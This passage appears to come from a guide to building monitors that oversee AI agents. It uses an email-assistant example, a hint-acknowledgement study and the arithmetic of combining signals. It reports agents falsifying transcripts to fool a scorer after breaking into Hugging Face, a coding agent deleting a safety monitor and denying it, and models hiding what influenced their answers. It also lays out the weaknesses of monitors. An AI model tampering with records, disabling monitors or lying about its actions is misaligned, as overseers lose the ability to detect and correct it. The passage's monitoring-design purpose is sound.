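A monitor can get much of this evidence by looking at the effects of calls as well as the calls themselves. It can open an attachment, expand a mailing list into its members, and run a new program in an isolated copy of the system to see what it sends. This takes more engineering than reading text. It also slows the assistant down if every email has to wait, so a builder might hold only the calls that involve files covered by a rule.

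An action record shows what happened but often not why. If the assistant sends the totals to Rosa, it may have chosen her or picked the wrong line in the address book, and the trace may be the only evidence of which it did. The record also doesn't show plans the assistant has yet to carry out. These limits are consistent with OpenAI's finding that monitors reading only actions and answers do far worse than those that also read the trace.

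### Protecting the record

A record is good evidence only if the agent can't change it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they researched ways to falsify those transcripts. They falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. That percentage is rough because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

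Even so, Rein (2026) points out in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in traces and logs, and that current systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour. Rein recommends treating an agent's transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input that may be false or written to mislead whatever reads it. The systems that record and display this input should then get the same protection as other security-critical software.

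For the estate, the mail server should keep its own log under an account that the assistant can't use, and the monitor should compare that log with the assistant's transcript. If the transcript shows an email to Dana but the server delivered one to Rosa, the monitor should raise an alarm, whatever the trace contains. AI monitors typically work alongside ordinary security or network monitoring, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so many organisations already have suitable records.

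### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

The assistant's final answer can supply a name that its reasoning left out. If the assistant tells the user "I've sent Rosa the totals", the monitor can work out who the reasoning was referring to. If the assistant says "I've sent the auditor the totals" when the email went to Rosa, the contradiction is a reason to flag the case.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured how often a model's reasoning and answer differ in whether they acknowledge a hint. Twelve open models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

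| Where the hint-related words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

On this measure, a monitor that reads only answers would gain 5,820 cases by adding the reasoning, while one that reads only reasoning would gain 48 by adding the answers. The share of cases acknowledged only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so anyone building a monitor needs figures for the model it will check.

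The most common pattern in the gap was a single-letter answer, which leaves no room to acknowledge anything, so much of the gap isn't really concealment. A few answers did disguise the influence. One prompt attributed its hint to unauthorised access to an answer key, and the answer called this "the given information". In another case, DeepSeek-R1 justified its choice with a medical explanation that was not in its reasoning.

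Young notes that a word search misses paraphrase and indirect reference, so the 11.8% may include acknowledgements in other words as well as true omissions. The search can also produce false matches, because its list includes common words like "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". These words are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning than in a short answer, which would exaggerate the gap.

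Young suggests flagging any difference between the reasoning and the answer. That would probably raise far too many alarms, since answers are supposed to be shorter and nearly always leave something out. The study includes only cases where the hint had worked, so it can't be used to estimate how often this would raise false alarms. A more practical check would compare only the facts that a rule covers, which for the estate are who received which file.

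### Asking the model what it meant

A monitor that can't tell who "her" refers to can also ask the assistant. Guan and colleagues found preliminary evidence that follow-up questions made models easier to monitor, which suggests that this is worth trying.

The best time to ask is before the assistant sends anything. If it answers "Dana", the system can allow an email to Dana and block one to anyone else. The answer then doesn't have to accurately describe what the assistant meant, because the system only allows emails that match the answer.

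An answer given afterwards is weaker evidence. The model writes it as new text, with the trace as input, and may give a sensible interpretation of "her" instead of the one that led to the email. DeepSeek-R1's medical explanation shows that a model can supply a reason that played no visible part in its reasoning. A model can also deny what it did. According to *Who watches the watcher when the watcher is a file*, a blog post by the developer slabb, OpenAI disclosed that one of its coding agents had deleted a safety monitor and then denied it.

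An admission is useful mainly because it shows the monitor what to check, and a denial shouldn't cancel a flag. The question should be open, such as "Who will receive the totals?", because "You mean Dana, don't you?" suggests an answer. A builder can ask several copies of the model the question without disturbing the original task. If the copies disagree, the reference is probably ambiguous in the trace, but they may also agree because they are all making the same mistake.

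Each question requires another response and, when asked before an action, delays that action. For the estate, it makes sense to ask only when an instruction about totals or hours doesn't identify the recipient.

### Combining signals whose errors overlap

An extra signal helps most when it catches what the others miss. Suppose a text monitor misses 50 of 200 breaches and wrongly flags 200 of 10,000 harmless texts. Its builder can add another text monitor or a probe, each of which also flags 200 of the harmless texts.

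| | Adding another text monitor | Adding a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches the addition misses by itself | 40 | 60 |
| Breaches that both signals miss | 34 | 18 |
| Harmless texts that both signals flag | 150 | 10 |
| Detection rate if either flag counts | 83% | 91% |
| False-alarm rate if either flag counts | 2.5% | 3.9% |

The other text monitor is better than the probe when each is used alone, but it adds less to the original monitor because it tends to misread the same pronouns. If the two text monitors' errors were independent, only about 10 breaches (50 × 40/200) would get past both, instead of 34.

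The probe's advantage comes with a higher combined false-alarm rate, because its false alarms mostly fall on different texts from the monitor's. Before choosing, the builder should raise the thresholds for the probe and monitor until their combined false-alarm rate is also 2.5%, then compare detection rates again.

Overlapping errors also affect how much agreement is worth. If 1% of all texts are breaches, a flag from the original monitor alone means a 27% chance of a breach. The two text monitors both flag 144 of the 200 breaches (72%) and 1.5% of harmless texts, so when they agree, the chance is:

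0.01 × 0.72 / (0.01 × 0.72 + 0.99 × 0.015) ≈ 33%

A builder who assumed independent errors would have calculated 94%. When the original monitor and the probe agree, the chance is about 85%.

Cunningham and colleagues found this sort of difference on attack attempts, where their probe's scores were less closely correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. But they trained the probe on labels from a text classifier, and a probe trained that way may learn the classifier's mistakes. Action records can share errors with text monitors too. If an old staff list still names Dana as the auditor, a text monitor and an address check that both use the list will miss the same breach.

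To find out how often the signals fail together, the builder has to run all of them on the same matched pairs and count the shared failures. With three signals, the builder also has to count the breaches that all three miss, because the counts for each pair of signals don't determine that number.

The builder can then match the response to the strength of the evidence. In the example, the system could stop the action automatically when both the monitor and the probe flag a text, and send the text for review when only one does. It would then stop 54% of breaches and interrupt 0.1% of harmless work, while reviewers would receive another 37% of breaches and 3.8% of harmless texts.
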